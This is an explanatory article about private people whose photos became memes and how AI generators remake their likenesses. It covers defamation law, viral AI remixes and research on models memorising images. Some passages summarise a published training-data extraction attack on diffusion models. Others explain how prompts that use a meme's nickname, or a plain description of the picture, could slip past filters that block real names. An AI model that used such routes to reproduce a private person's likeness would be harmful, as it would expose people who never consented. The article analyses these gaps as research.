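# Generating new content with the likeness of people from viral memes

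## How private people end up in memes, and what generative AI adds

An internet meme is a picture, clip or phrase that people copy from one another and change as they pass it on. Many of the best-known show someone who never sought attention, such as a teenager in a doorway, a baby on a beach with a raised fist, or a boy with braces in a school yearbook. For years strangers mostly typed new words over these pictures, or cut out the figure and pasted it somewhere else. Image and video generators now let them make new scenes in which the same person appears to do things they never did. The people pictured have responded in different ways, from selling the original file to suing.

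### From a family photo to a template

The fixed part of a picture meme is its template, the image that people reuse with new captions or edits. Researchers who build software to recognise memes use the term in much the same way. *Beyond Meme Templates* (2025) defines a meme as matching a template if it uses that template as its background, and takes 1,288 template images from Imgflip, a website where users pick a picture and caption it. Some researchers use the term more broadly, and *A Template Is All You Meme* (2023) counts a sound effect from the game Roblox as a template. For memes about private people, the narrow sense is enough, and the template is one photo or a few seconds of video.

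A meme subject is the real person shown in a photo or clip that became a meme. The meme template soon gets a title, which tends to replace the person's name. *Clustering Internet Memes Through Template Matching and Multi-Dimensional Similarity* (2025) prompts a language model to give each template a title and list the "entities" in it. Its worked example, which uses a child's yearbook photo, lists the child only as "boy".

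Scumbag Steve is a good example of how a private photo becomes a meme. Around 2006, Susan Boston, who was taking a photography class, photographed her 16-year-old son Blake in a doorway at home, wearing a backwards cap and a coat with a furry collar. In Know Your Meme's *Blake Boston Revisits Becoming 'Scumbag Steve' As We Catch Up With Him* (2021), he recalled being annoyed because his sister was taking hours to get ready, and said his mother took the picture just as he was about to speak. He hated having his picture taken. QC Voices' *Good Guy Greg, Scumbag Steve* quotes an earlier interview in which he said she was "torturing me for photos". His mother posted the photos on Myspace.

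The picture stayed there for about five years. On 20 January 2011, according to Know Your Meme's *Where Are They Now?* (2025), someone uploaded several copies to a humour forum on Reddit, each with a caption about a petty offence, such as "Asks to borrow a lighter, permanently" or "Has a girlfriend, still hits on ..." Readers recognised the type at once and wrote more captions.

Boston found out about the meme in early 2011, when he saw 105 Facebook messages waiting. Strangers wanted to know whose girlfriend he had slept with and accused him of stealing their lighters. They called him Steve, which is his father's name, so he wondered whether they had confused the two. His pregnant girlfriend saw the pictures and thought he had cheated on her. People got hold of the family's phone numbers and called at all hours. His mother, Susan Boston, feared that she had ruined his chances of a good job.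 Orsini reported in *Raising Scumbag Steve*, for the Daily Dot, that she had no idea strangers would reuse the image for laughs, or even that they could.

Boston later embraced the meme, after a cheering crowd at ROFLCon, a convention on web culture, changed his mind in 2012. He recorded raps as Scumbag Steve, worked on a campaign for Brisk iced tea, and sold an NFT of the meme (a blockchain token tied to a digital file) for more than $57,000. In 2021 he told Know Your Meme that he would not stop his mother from taking the photo if he could go back. He was promoting the NFT auction at the time, which is a reason to compare that interview with *MEMES, Part 2*, a WBUR radio episode on the same family. According to the episode, the meme became a bargaining chip in a custody battle, complicated his meeting with his birth mother, and caused anxiety attacks.

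Many meme templates show people who were already public figures. *memeBot* (2020), a system that generates memes automatically, used a set of templates in which Bad Luck Brian, Success Kid and Disaster Girl appear beside Leonardo DiCaprio and Captain Picard of *Star Trek*. Software can caption all of these pictures in the same way, but the people in them are in different positions. DiCaprio chose a career in front of cameras and was famous before the meme, and the picture shows him playing a role. People usually use a politician's picture to comment on what the politician does in office. In contrast, KPBS's *Internet Memes And 'The Right To Be Forgotten'* (2015) notes that the people behind Scumbag Steve, Overly Attached Girlfriend and Bad Luck Brian did not intend to become famous. Some people fall in between. Taylor Armstrong, whose tearful face is half of the "woman yelling at a cat" meme,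 had agreed to appear on a reality show but not to become a meme.

Becoming a meme does not necessarily harm a private person. Kyle Craven, the boy in the Bad Luck Brian yearbook photo, told WBUR's *MEMES, Bonus* (2021) that his viral fame had brought him nothing but good luck.

### Private person or public figure?

American defamation law, which deals with false statements that damage a reputation, separates private people from public ones using a test that comes mainly from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). A magazine had accused Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, of taking part in a communist plot against the police, and the Court had to decide what he must prove to recover damages. Public officials and public figures must show "actual malice," meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. States may set a lower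 bar for private people, as long as they require some fault.

The Court described two kinds of public figure. A person with pervasive fame or notoriety is a public figure for all purposes. A limited-purpose public figure "voluntarily injects himself or is drawn into" a particular public controversy and is a public figure only for the issues in it. Everyone else is a private person. Gertz was a private person, although he had published books and sat on civic bodies. None of the prospective jurors had heard of him.

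The Court gave two reasons for the distinction. Public figures can usually reach an audience when they want to answer a falsehood, and, more importantly to the Court, they have generally invited attention. The justices accepted that someone might become a public figure without any purposeful action, but thought such cases must be "exceedingly rare."

A meme subject doesn't fit well into any of these categories. Boston's worldwide recognition resembles pervasive fame, but few people who knew his face knew his name, and he had no part in public affairs. There was also no controversy for him to join. In *Time v. Firestone* (1976), a case about press coverage of a divorce, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat every dispute that interests the public as a "public controversy". In *Wolston v. Reader's Digest* (1979), the Court considered a man who had drawn 15 newspaper stories in six weeks by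 failing to answer a grand jury subpoena, and whom a book later listed as a Soviet agent. The Court held that news coverage alone does not turn a private individual into a public figure.

Under those rulings, Boston was a private person on the day he opened his messages, but the label fits less well a year or two later. Wolston never discussed his case with the press and went back to a quiet life, and the Court relied partly on his silence. Meme subjects, however, often give interviews, sell merchandise and appear on stage, sometimes because they are already famous and may as well earn something from it. Still, it is not obvious that a man who raps in character has given up protection against a false claim about his marriage. The Court's point about answering back also looks odd here, because Boston easily found journalists who would listen, yet his early attempts to stop the meme failed.

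McMullen, in *A How-To Guide for When Your Favorite Meme Account Is Defamed*, finds that courts have struggled to produce concrete rules for social-media "micro-fame", and Batza, in *Trending Now*, names the public-figure doctrine as one of the biggest hurdles for people who sue after an online pile-on. Sanders and Miller (2014), in *Revitalizing Rosenbloom*, propose that courts consider whether the speech involves a matter of public concern, rather than whether a well-known viral video makes someone a public figure. If the speech does involve such a matter, every plaintiff, private or public, would have to prove actual malice. This would revive an approach the Supreme Court rejected in *Gertz* and leave meme subjects with less protection whenever a caption was political. A joke about a lighter would probably fall outside the rule, though "public concern" in the 1971 opinion that inspired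 the proposal was broad enough to include morality and the arts.

Platforms, like courts, have to decide whether a person in a meme is a public figure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Facebook v. Sullivan* describes platforms' content moderation policies as a second system for settling disputes over harmful speech about people. In either system, the public-figure label is of limited use here. Under *Gertz*, it determines how hard a defamation case is to win, but not whether anyone may make a new picture of the person.

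### Four kinds of reuse

*Captioning* adds new words to an unchanged template. The photo remains a true record of a moment, and anything false is in the text, which anyone can see was added later. The caption makes a new claim about the person's conduct or character. According to the culture blog Laughing Squid, Reddit users invented the whole Scumbag Steve character by adding white block text to one picture. Whether people apply such a claim to the real person depends a good deal on whether it is believable. A typical Bad Luck Brian caption is "Finds water in the desert. Drowns", which nobody could take as news about Craven. But it was plausible that Boston, the man in the Scumbag Steve photo, kept other people's lighters, and both strangers and his girlfriend believed things of that sort about him. When his relatives began analysing his childhood for an explanation, the family had to tell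 them that Steve was a separate character.

*Editing* cuts the subject out of an existing picture or pastes them into another, which can imply that the person was in a certain place or with certain people. The face and expression still come from a real moment, so an editor can only use what a camera caught. In the Scumbag Steve meme, the hat spread furthest, as users pasted it onto other people's heads. A politician in the hat is a joke about the politician, and viewers learn almost nothing from it about Blake Boston, the man in the original photo, who named the political versions among his favourites. Pasting in Boston's face would have implied that he was there or was associated with the people shown.

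*Generating new pictures or video* can show a person in a moment that never happened. In *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) use "likeness generation" for a generative model's photorealistic replication of a person's identifying features, after training on enough images of that person. They distinguish it from older deepfakes, which typically swapped a face into existing footage. Likeness generation doesn't depend on existing footage, so the user can choose the place, the pose and the act. It also takes far less skill. The user only has to write a prompt if the model has already learned the face, and otherwise supplies a reference image too.

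A generated photo of Boston taking a lighter from a stranger's pocket would show an invented event that looks like evidence for the old caption. Viewers could no longer ignore the words and be left with a real photo. This matters more for a meme subject than for a film star. Most people have seen thousands of pictures of DiCaprio and know roughly what his life looks like, but they know Boston from one photo, so they have little to compare a second one with.

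Bariach and colleagues surveyed court cases and found no objective test for what counts as a likeness, so they based their definition on viewers' perception. They define a likeness as a visual depiction that "sufficiently identifies a person" and probably leaves viewers unsure whether it represents that individual. In one case they discuss, a model on an album cover by the rapper Cardi B bore a man's back tattoos and showed no face, and the court left it to the jury to decide whether the man was identifiable. By the same reasoning, a picture of a stranger's face in Boston's cap and coat, in that doorway, might identify Boston to millions of people who have never heard his name. The definition covers only what can be seen, although likeness in the wider sense also includes a voice.

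Most of the harms in their taxonomy arise when someone distributes the picture, since the person who generated it knows that it is artificial. Sexual images are a partial exception, and sexual images of children a full one, because making them is itself harmful. Their paper classifies harms from earlier literature, mostly on deepfakes, and does not measure how often generated likenesses hurt anyone. One of its categories describes what Boston went through in 2011. The authors point out that private people have to ask each platform for removals, which is slow and leaves the burden of denial on them.

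*Writing stories* needs no picture. A language model can produce a page about Scumbag Steve's first day at work as easily as a caption, and prose can include claims that an image cannot, such as claims about motives, private conversations or a past. The name matters most here. A story about "Steve", the man who never returns a lighter, is about a stock character whom Blake Boston himself has played for money, while the same story about Boston, his girlfriend and their child is an invented account of an identifiable family. A good deal of writing falls between the two, using the meme's title but borrowing details from the real man's life. Stories written by an AI model are generative reuse, as generated pictures are.

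### Whose permission?

Permission to use a picture can come from the photographer, the person shown or, if that person is a child, a parent, but permission from one does not count as permission from the others. The photographer usually owns the copyright, and the person shown may have a right over their likeness, depending on where they live.

Boston's mother was both the photographer and his parent, and in 2006 she could arguably decide for him. When the captions appeared he was an adult, and she told Orsini that she had no role in managing his career. Know Your Meme's *Laney Griner, Mother of Success Kid* (2021) recounts that Griner likewise took the beach photo of her baby son Sam that became Success Kid. She could speak as both photographer and parent, while Sam could not yet speak. A mother in South Carolina was in a harder position. KPBS reported in 2015 that she had recently found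 out that thousands of people were sharing birthday pictures of her two-year-old daughter, who had a rare disorder, without having asked either of them.

Generating a new image changes who can be asked for permission. If a user uploads the meme template as a reference image, the photographer can still identify the photo that was used. If the model draws on what it learned in training, the new picture has no photographer and may not copy any particular photograph, but it still shows the person from the meme.

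## Famous memes remade by image and video generators

Two product launches led large numbers of people to make new content about meme subjects with AI models. In June 2024 people used Luma AI's Dream Machine to turn memes into short videos, which showed the subjects doing things they had never done. In March 2025 people had ChatGPT redraw memes in the style of the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli. These drawings mostly kept the existing picture and changed its style.

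### Dream Machine, June 2024

Dream Machine makes a short video from a still image and a text prompt. Luma AI released it on 12 June 2024. Three days later, according to Know Your Meme's *Dream Machine Luma AI Extended Memes*, the X user Madni Aghadi posted a thread of picture memes converted into video, including Distracted Boyfriend, Disaster Girl, Success Kid and Captain Picard's facepalm. Looper's *AI Is Turning Iconic Memes Into Videos & It's Incredibly Creepy* reported that the first post had more than 25 million views.

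That post used Distracted Boyfriend, a photo of a man turning to look at a passing woman while his girlfriend stares at him in shock. In the video, he begins to follow the other woman. Tom's Guide's *People are using Luma Dream Machine to animate memes* compared the couple to video-game characters stuck on each other, and Looper noted that the girlfriend's face was badly distorted. One X user complained that the software had turned one of the women into a young girl, so that the meme showed a grown man stalking a child. Unlike an accusation in a caption, which someone chooses, this far worse one seems to have come from a rendering fault.

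The Success Kid clip was harmless by comparison. The baby shakes his fist a little, rocks back and forth, and stares into the distance. Disaster Girl, a photo of four-year-old Zoë Roth smiling at the camera while a house burns behind her, fared worse. Harrison Dupré, in *People Are Using AI to Turn Memes Into Videos*, describes a version in which a firefighter walks forward while Roth's face changes several times and becomes that of another young child, who runs toward the fire. Cooper (2024), in *AI turns famous disaster girl meme into a video*, describes a version in which two firefighters approach the camera and Roth has a ponytail and a high-visibility vest. Users objected to the quality of the meme rather than to what the clip did to Roth, complaining that the firefighters had taken over the scene and that her reaction, the point of the joke, was gone.

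The Picard clip drew mockery for a different reason: the picture comes from a television show and, as one X user pointed out, anyone can find the real scene on YouTube. A commenter on Know Your Meme complained that the software had "just invented a whole new person". Viewers can check what Picard does next by watching the episode, which they can't do for Zoë Roth or Sam Griner, the baby in Success Kid, because their memes don't come from a show.

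Other users extended memes that were already videos. In one of these versions, a shadowy figure appears behind the boy who answers "21" in the "9 + 10" clip. Know Your Meme recorded more than 29 million views of this version in three days. The Drum's *This new TikTok trend puts spooky twists on old memes with AI* (2024) reports that this became a genre, in which mysterious figures seem to travel back in time and stop a viral moment from happening. An example based on the TikTok Rizz Party video, which shows a group of boys at a party, had more than five million plays. The real footage at the start of such a clip makes the joke work and also makes it harder to see where the generated part begins.

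Tom's Guide, Harrison Dupré and Cooper all covered the clips without quoting anyone shown in the original pictures. Distracted Boyfriend has become something of a standard test for AI video tools, and The Daily Dot observed that it reappears whenever a company launches one.

### ChatGPT and the Ghibli-style remakes, March 2025

OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT on 25 March 2025. Within days, users were uploading memes with a short instruction such as "Convert this meme into a Studio Ghibli-style illustration", the example in The Daily Dot's list of 21 popular results. The list includes Disaster Girl, Distracted Boyfriend, the woman yelling at a cat, and a small boy giving an adult a sceptical look, as well as George W. Bush, Bernie Sanders and the fictional advertising man Don Draper. The same instruction worked for private people and politicians alike.

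A Ghibli-style Disaster Girl redraws the smile and the fire. It depicts no new event, so it is closer to a tracing of the photo than to the Luma clips. It also falls outside Bariach and colleagues' definition of likeness generation, which requires a photorealistic result. People still recognise the meme at once because the pose and setting stay the same. Some users also kept the habit of captioning memes. One remake of the sceptical boy had a caption expressing doubt that anyone could turn a popular meme into anime and have people simply like it.

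The public argument was about artists. O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI had made ChatGPT refuse requests to imitate a living artist but allowed "broader studio styles". They quoted a copyright lawyer, an artist who called the trend exploitation, and a man who had converted a photo of his cat. They mentioned Disaster Girl but did not quote Roth or any other meme subject. At launch, OpenAI said it applied tighter limits when a user supplied pictures of real people, especially on nudity and graphic violence. The Ghibli-style Disaster Girl, a gentle cartoon of a child at a house fire, was well within those limits.

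### A photo supplied by the user

In both waves, users typically gave the software the meme itself, which is the simplest of the three ways a generator can reproduce a meme subject's face. The model may also have learned the picture during training, or someone may have built a small add-on model from photos of that person.

A reference image is a picture that a user supplies so that the output will resemble the person or scene in it. Software converts the picture into numbers that describe its contents, and the generator uses those numbers alongside the text prompt to build the new picture. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026), a technical history of the field, illustrates the principle with an older kind of model that learns from pairs of images, such as a painted image and a matching realistic photo, and then uses a new input picture to shape its output. According to OpenAI's *Introducing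 4o Image Generation* (2025), the ChatGPT generator can "analyze and learn from user-uploaded images" and work their details into the result.

The software developer Simon Willison gave ChatGPT a selfie and asked it to add a bear. The resulting image had a smiling grizzly over his shoulder, and he said it was "very clearly me". One photo was enough for a recognisable likeness, though the generator garbled the lettering on his T-shirt and added a second earbud that was not visible in the selfie.

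A video tool has to make up much more than that. Disaster Girl shows Roth's face from one angle at one instant, but a five-second clip needs the other side of her head, how she walks and what she does next. This is probably why faces drifted in the Luma clips and why Roth gained a ponytail. Better models will make fewer visible mistakes, but they will still have to make up what the photo doesn't show.

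A model can reproduce anyone's likeness from a reference image, without earlier knowledge of the person. Meme subjects are more exposed than ordinary people only because thousands of strangers already have their photo and a joke to continue.

### A picture learned in training

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a training image closely without receiving it as a reference image. The most common image generators in this research are diffusion models. During training, software mixes random noise into a picture, and the model learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt.

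*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) writes the noised version of a picture x as √a·x + √(1−a)·ε, where ε is the noise and a falls from 1 for a clean picture to 0 for pure noise. Training reduces the average squared error of the model's guesses at ε across all pictures in the collection. If a photo occurs 500 times, it counts 500 times in that average, so getting that photo exactly right lowers the average error a lot. In the extreme case, the model's best guess for a certain prompt is the photo itself.

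Nasr and colleagues, whose paper later researchers usually cite as Carlini et al., set out to recover such photos from Stable Diffusion, a free image generator trained on 160 million pictures. They proceeded as follows:

1. They identified the 350,000 training pictures with the most near-copies in the collection.
2. They used each picture's caption as a prompt and generated 500 images from it, or 175 million in total.
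3. For each caption they looked for at least ten outputs that were almost identical to one another. Random starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so a group like this suggests that the model is repeating something.
4. They compared the suspicious outputs with the training pictures, and counted a match if the distance between the two was at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The team found 94 matches, or 109 when they judged by eye. Typing "Ann Graham Lotz", for example, returned a nearly identical copy of her Wikipedia profile photo. People were the main subject of 58% of the recovered pictures. Most of the pictures had at least 100 near-copies in the training set, but the search deliberately favoured such pictures and was unlikely to find many others.

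By the strict measure, the attack recovered about one in 3,700 of the pictures it tried. The rate was much higher for Imagen, a Google model that was not public at the time, which reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated pictures in its training data. The rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers tried only the very top of the list for Imagen. Heavy duplication makes memorisation more likely, but Imagen also reproduced three pictures that occurred only once in its training data.

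The researchers' definition of memorisation excludes new pictures of a recognisable person, which matters for meme subjects. When they prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced an obvious Obama who matched no particular training picture. They didn't count this as memorisation, but warned that such pictures could harm privacy too. Training data shows Obama in thousands of settings, so a model can learn his face separately from any one photo. The training pictures of Sam Griner as a baby probably repeat the same fist and the same beach, so a model may be good at reproducing Success Kid and poor at showing that child anywhere else.

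### Why memes are likely candidates, and what newer models do

Almost by definition, a successful meme template has been copied many times. Every captioned version reuses the same photo, and websites repost the popular ones. Developers who collect pictures from the open web will pick up many copies. The page text around them often includes the meme's title, so the model can learn to connect that title with the picture.

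Developers know about this problem, and one remedy is to remove near-copies before training. It isn't clear how well that works for memes, since the words on each version make the copies differ. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) describes a similar category from memorisation research, *template verbatim*, which covers outputs that share the overall layout of a training image but differ in details such as colours or textures. "Template" has a looser meaning there than it does for memes, but a hundred captioned copies of one photo would fit the description well.

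Newer models copy less obviously. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) tested whether Stable Diffusion 3.5 still reproduced a picture layout that an early version had memorised. It no longer rebuilt the whole image, but recognisable elements remained, such as a person in a specific pose, and could be traced to the source picture. Much of the surviving material came from online shops, where a leftover pose does little harm, but most people who have spent time online would recognise Success Kid from a baby with a raised fist on a beach.

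The best evidence on famous pictures comes from *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025). The study gave five models only the titles of 767 well-known works, such as *The Scream* and *The Dark Side of the Moon*, and generated ten images for each. It counted an image as recognisable if a standard image-comparison model rated it similar enough to the original. To measure copying, it divided each recognisable image into 16 patches and counted how many closely matched part of the original. Judgements from 300 crowd workers agreed well with both measures.

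For still pictures, such as paintings and album covers, an average of 62% of the images from Google's Imagen 4 were recognisable, and 28% of the patches in those images matched the original. The figures for Flux Schnell, a freely downloadable model, were 40% and 11%. Models that recognised more titles often copied more too. A combined score rewards pictures that people can identify but that reuse little of the original. No model scored higher on it than Stable Diffusion 3, which recognised titles fairly well and copied less. Across all five models, only 12 to 27% of recognised works had a high combined score.

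The works in this experiment were artworks, albums, photographs, films, television series and animation. Neither this experiment nor those of Nasr and colleagues included memes as a category. Duplication makes it reasonable to infer that generators have memorised famous meme templates, but these experiments did not measure this.

Some findings suggest that generators may not reproduce memes readily. In a closer look at Stable Diffusion 2.1, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic found that older works were easier to evoke than recent ones, and most memes are younger than the web. A distinctive title mattered more than the number of related pictures in the training data, which helped only modestly. *Wish You Were Here* occurs often in the data, but the model almost never produced the Pink Floyd album cover, presumably because people also use those words in many other contexts. By this measure, "Scumbag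 Steve" should be a strong cue and "Disaster Girl" a weaker one. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic also cite work by van Noord and Garcia, who found no evidence that iconic images have an outsized influence on generators.

The percentages above also don't measure how often the generated face looked like the person in the meme. An image can score as similar to Disaster Girl because it has a burning house and a child in the foreground, even if the child looks nothing like Roth.

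Laboratory attacks also have help that ordinary users lack. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier methods relied on aids such as known captions, access to the training pictures or large-scale filtering. Without such aids, a user is unlikely to copy an obscure photo by accident. But a user who types a meme's title may be supplying the caption that the researchers had to look up.

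### Add-on models of one person

If a general image generator cannot reproduce a face well, someone can train an add-on model, a small file that makes the generator reliably produce one subject, such as an art style, an object or a person. The most common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the large model unchanged and trains only a small set of extra numbers on pictures of the subject. Anyone who downloads the file and the matching generator can then place that person in any scene by describing it.

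*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted such models on Civitai, a website where users share them. By the end of 2024, 34,439 models carried the site's "Celebrity" tag, which creators use for models of identifiable people, and users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times. Four in five were LoRA models. The researchers also hand-labelled a separate set of Stable Diffusion and Flux models from Civitai and another site, Hugging Face. In that set, 2,083 models depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those depicted women.

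Many of the "Celebrity" models depicted people whom few would call celebrities. More than 1,000 had tags linking the subject to Instagram, and one of those subjects had fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the 100 most-downloaded models, 13 depicted internet personalities. The study shows that people build these models of little-known individuals, but it has no separate count of meme subjects.

Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so their figures cover the supply and downloads of models, not what people made with them. The tags suggest a good deal of sexual use. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", although Civitai prohibits suggestive depictions of real people. Civitai also bans photorealistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no models designed to produce them. Hugging Face prohibits publishing content without the consent of the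 person shown, yet the researchers found almost 200 models of identifiable people there.

An add-on model needs several photos of its subject, so a person who appears online in a single picture is a poor candidate. This gives some protection to meme subjects who stayed out of sight afterwards, but not to those who gave interviews, went to conventions and posted selfies with fans. Generating from a reference image puts both groups at equal risk because it takes only one picture.

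### Requests that give only the nickname

One common-sense protection is to block prompts that name a real person, but this could fail for meme subjects because the public rarely uses their names. A filter that lists "Zoë Roth" would stop a request for Zoë Roth at a barbecue, but it could miss the same request for "Disaster Girl", which contains no name. If the model has learned to connect that phrase with the photo, the output could still resemble her. "Scumbag Steve" includes a first name, but the man in that meme is called Blake Boston.

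This is an inference from how filters and training work, not from a test on memes. The closest experiment partly supports it. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic removed every title that contained a named person or place, including the *Mona Lisa*, and the models still produced recognisable versions of many of the remaining works, so a phrase without a proper name can also prompt a model to reproduce a particular picture.

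The same researchers then changed the wording, either by swapping a word for a synonym, so that "The Scream" became "The Shriek", or by replacing the title with a plain description of the picture. Recognition fell in both cases, but generally less with the description, which often preserved the main visual structure. So adding "Success Kid" to a list of blocked phrases would not necessarily stop someone who described a baby on a beach with a clenched fist and a determined look.

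Creators of add-on models already use indirect names for real people. When Hawkins and colleagues decided which models depicted real people, they had to include those labelled with a character's name instead of the actor's, such as "Walter White" for Bryan Cranston. A search for the actor's name alone would have missed these models. Creators could likewise label a model of a private person with the title of a meme.

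Everyday requests are harder to interpret. Know Your Meme records a Reddit user who asked ChatGPT to recreate "Distracted Boyfriend" in the style of *South Park*. A user may also upload the photo along with the title, in which case the photo would supply the likeness regardless of the wording. A text-only filter cannot catch a request such as "make this move" sent with a photo.

Checking output images as well as prompts would close part of the gap, and OpenAI said at launch that it moderated both. But a company would need a stored picture of a private person to recognise them in an output. It could store the meme templates, which are few and easy to find, and flag close matches. That might catch a remake of the original scene, but it would be less reliable for an image of Zoë Roth as an adult in a new setting. Catching those images too would require a face database of people who never asked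 to be in one. Blocking meme titles would be simpler, but it would also stop harmless requests for a picture of a successful child or help with a caption.

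## Three boys edited into new scenes: Little Fatty, Star Wars Kid and the 67 Kid

People were editing strangers into invented scenes by hand long before AI could generate them. In 2003, they pasted the face of Qian Zhijun (Little Fatty), a teenage schoolboy from Shanghai, onto film posters and paintings. That same year, they edited video of Ghyslain Raza (Star Wars Kid), a teenage schoolboy from Quebec, to give him a lightsaber and insert him into existing films. In August 2025, users turned the 67 Kid, a boy from a basketball video, into a horror figure, partly with what looks like AI video.

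### Little Fatty

In spring 2003, someone photographed 16-year-old Qian glancing sideways among his classmates at a traffic-safety class, according to China Daily's *百变小胖* (2006). The photo reached the web without his name, and users called him Xiao Pang, or Little Fatty. They practised Photoshop on his face, substituting him for Harry Potter, Marilyn Monroe, the Mona Lisa and every star on the poster for Zhang Yimou's film *Hero*. Whenever a poster for a big new film came out, a Little Fatty version soon followed. Users also wrote him a short story, "The Legend of Xiao Pang", which China Digital Times mentioned in a post on the edits.

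Accounts differ on when the photo was taken and who posted it. Know Your Meme's *Little Fatty* dates it to 2002 and places the edits on American forums by early 2003, which is too early for a photo taken in spring 2003. China Daily reported that Qian didn't know who had taken or posted it. But he told the South China Morning Post, in *Sudden fame for Net's 'Little Fatty'*, that a teacher took it in class while he was being "a bit absent-minded" and then put it on a web forum. IOL's *Little Fatty hits the big time online* also reports that a teacher uploaded it.

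Who took the photo matters because the family considered legal action. *The new cultural revolution*, Coonan's article for The Independent, reports that Qian's mother wanted him to sue, but the family did not know whom. The people who made the edits hadn't signed them either. If a teacher did post the photo, the family could have held at least one adult responsible, someone at the boy's own school. Qian may have learned who posted it only after he had dropped the idea of suing.

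He came across the pictures in an internet café. He said the owner asked whether he was Xiao Pang and showed him a series of them. "When I saw that I was very angry and upset," he told Coonan. He later said that his teachers and classmates avoided the subject so as not to hurt him.

By late 2006 Qian liked edits that made him a hero, especially Russell Crowe in *Gladiator*. He hated bad retouching and edits that put his face on naked women, and he disliked seeing it on a porn star's body. The reports mention the sexual edits only briefly, among jokes about his weight, such as China Daily calling him "Harry Fatter". Yet the sexual edits used a schoolboy's face, even though Qian was 19 when he gave the interviews.

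His fame was slow to bring him work. He wrote to Gao Feng, a web designer who ran a site for obese people. Several others had already claimed to be Xiao Pang, so Gao thought the message was a hoax until Qian sent photos and they met. Gao became his manager. According to the Taipei Times (2006), Qian was still working part-time at a petrol station and attending vocational school in November 2006, and had earned nothing from the meme. He began hosting a television cooking show in January 2007. That July, China Daily's *Little Fatty likely to appear in Hollywood film* (2007) relayed a report that New Line Cinema had invited him to star in a thriller. He also expected to make his film debut in *Three Kingdoms*, a historical epic with Andy Lau, but the producers changed the script and cut his part. He starred in the 2010 film *The University Days of a Dog* and appeared in advertisements for companies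 including Pepsi and Canon.

Qian was a teenager who made a career out of edits he had not agreed to. His approval calls for some caution, though, because he gave most of these interviews while looking for work as an entertainer, with a manager promoting him. China Daily reported that he noticed people were "laughing out of goodwill", but it illustrated this with a line he "might have gushed" ("They really, really like me!") rather than one he said. Qian said that becoming an entertainer would mean losing "some of the pleasure of being a regular guy", which he had already partly lost because people stopped him in the street to ask whether he was Little Fatty.

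Interviews also gave the editors material. When Qian told a reporter that his idol was the comedian Jim Carrey, users put his face on Carrey's film posters within hours and retitled one of them *Fat and Fatter*.

### Star Wars Kid

Raza recorded his clip privately in November 2002, when he was 14. He was working on a *Star Wars* parody in his school's television studio in Trois-Rivières when he picked up a golf ball retriever, a long pole, and filmed himself swinging it like a lightsaber. In a later documentary, quoted in POV Magazine's *Now Streaming*, he said he had been working for hours and "wanted to mess around." He called the result slapstick "meant to be for my eyes only." He left the tape at school, where other students found it.

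They put it on Kazaa, a file-sharing network, in April 2003. Baio (2003), the American blogger who named the video "Star Wars Kid", wrote a few weeks later in *Finding the Star Wars Kid* that a friend of Raza's found the tape on 19 April and that Bryan Dube, who worked at the game company Raven Software, added the *Star Wars* effects on 24 April. According to court transcripts, the first upload was on the evening of 14 April, so Dube may have had ten days to make his version rather than five. Within another week or so, both versions had spread widely across gaming and technology sites.

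Other editors moved Raza into new settings. Know Your Meme's *Star Wars Kid* cites a *Matrix* version from late May 2003 and an *Attack of the Clones* version from August. Players could unlock him as a playable character in the 2004 skateboarding game *Tony Hawk's Underground 2*, and *Arrested Development* and *South Park* parodied him. The Viral Factory, a marketing company, estimated in November 2006 that people had watched the video more than 900 million times. That figure is rough because nobody could have counted views accurately across file-sharing networks and forums.

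Many of the people spreading the video liked Raza. Dube's version added the weapon he was pretending to hold. Baio called him "my new hero" and proposed buying him an iPod, and more than 400 people donated. Their support did not help much at school. In a 2013 interview with the Quebec magazine L'actualité, which Maclean’s summarised in *10 years later, ‘Star Wars Kid’ speaks out*, Raza said students climbed onto tables in the common room to insult him. He lost the few friends he had and changed schools. Strangers told him to kill himself, and he said he "couldn't help but feel worthless". Talk shows invited him, but he assumed they wanted a circus act.

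In these accounts Raza mostly blames what people said to him, and much of that was about the real recording. Nobody can tell how much harm the remixes added. They probably kept the clip circulating longer and brought it to more people, and a boy who hears jokes from strangers every day has little reason to care which version they watched. His experience may have differed from Qian's more because of how people treated each boy at school than because of how they edited his image.

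In July 2003 Raza's family sued the families of four schoolmates for C$250,000. They said he had suffered harassment and derision and would need psychiatric care indefinitely. They soon dropped the claim against one family and settled with the rest on 7 April 2006, three days before the trial was due to start, so no judge decided what the students owed him for releasing the tape. The suit covered only the release and did not name Baio, who hosted the video, or Dube, who edited it. Winning would not have removed any copies. Unlike Qian's family, Raza's family knew whom to sue, because the leak began at his school.

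### What Raza said as an adult

*Star Wars Kid: The Rise of the Digital Shadows*, a documentary directed by Mathieu Fournier, went online free on 31 March 2022. The National Film Board of Canada titled its press release *“Star Wars Kid” Ghyslain Raza breaks his silence for the first time* (2022), but Raza had already given an interview in 2013. That interview led to the film, because Raza met Fournier through the journalist who conducted it, according to McGill News' *A look back at the Star Wars Kid*. By 2022, Raza was studying for a doctorate in law.

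In the film, Raza points out that a young offender would have had a right to privacy, while he, as a victim of harassment, did not. Many legal systems keep young offenders' names out of the press so that one act won't follow them into adulthood, but newspapers around the world covered Raza even though he had only played with a pole.

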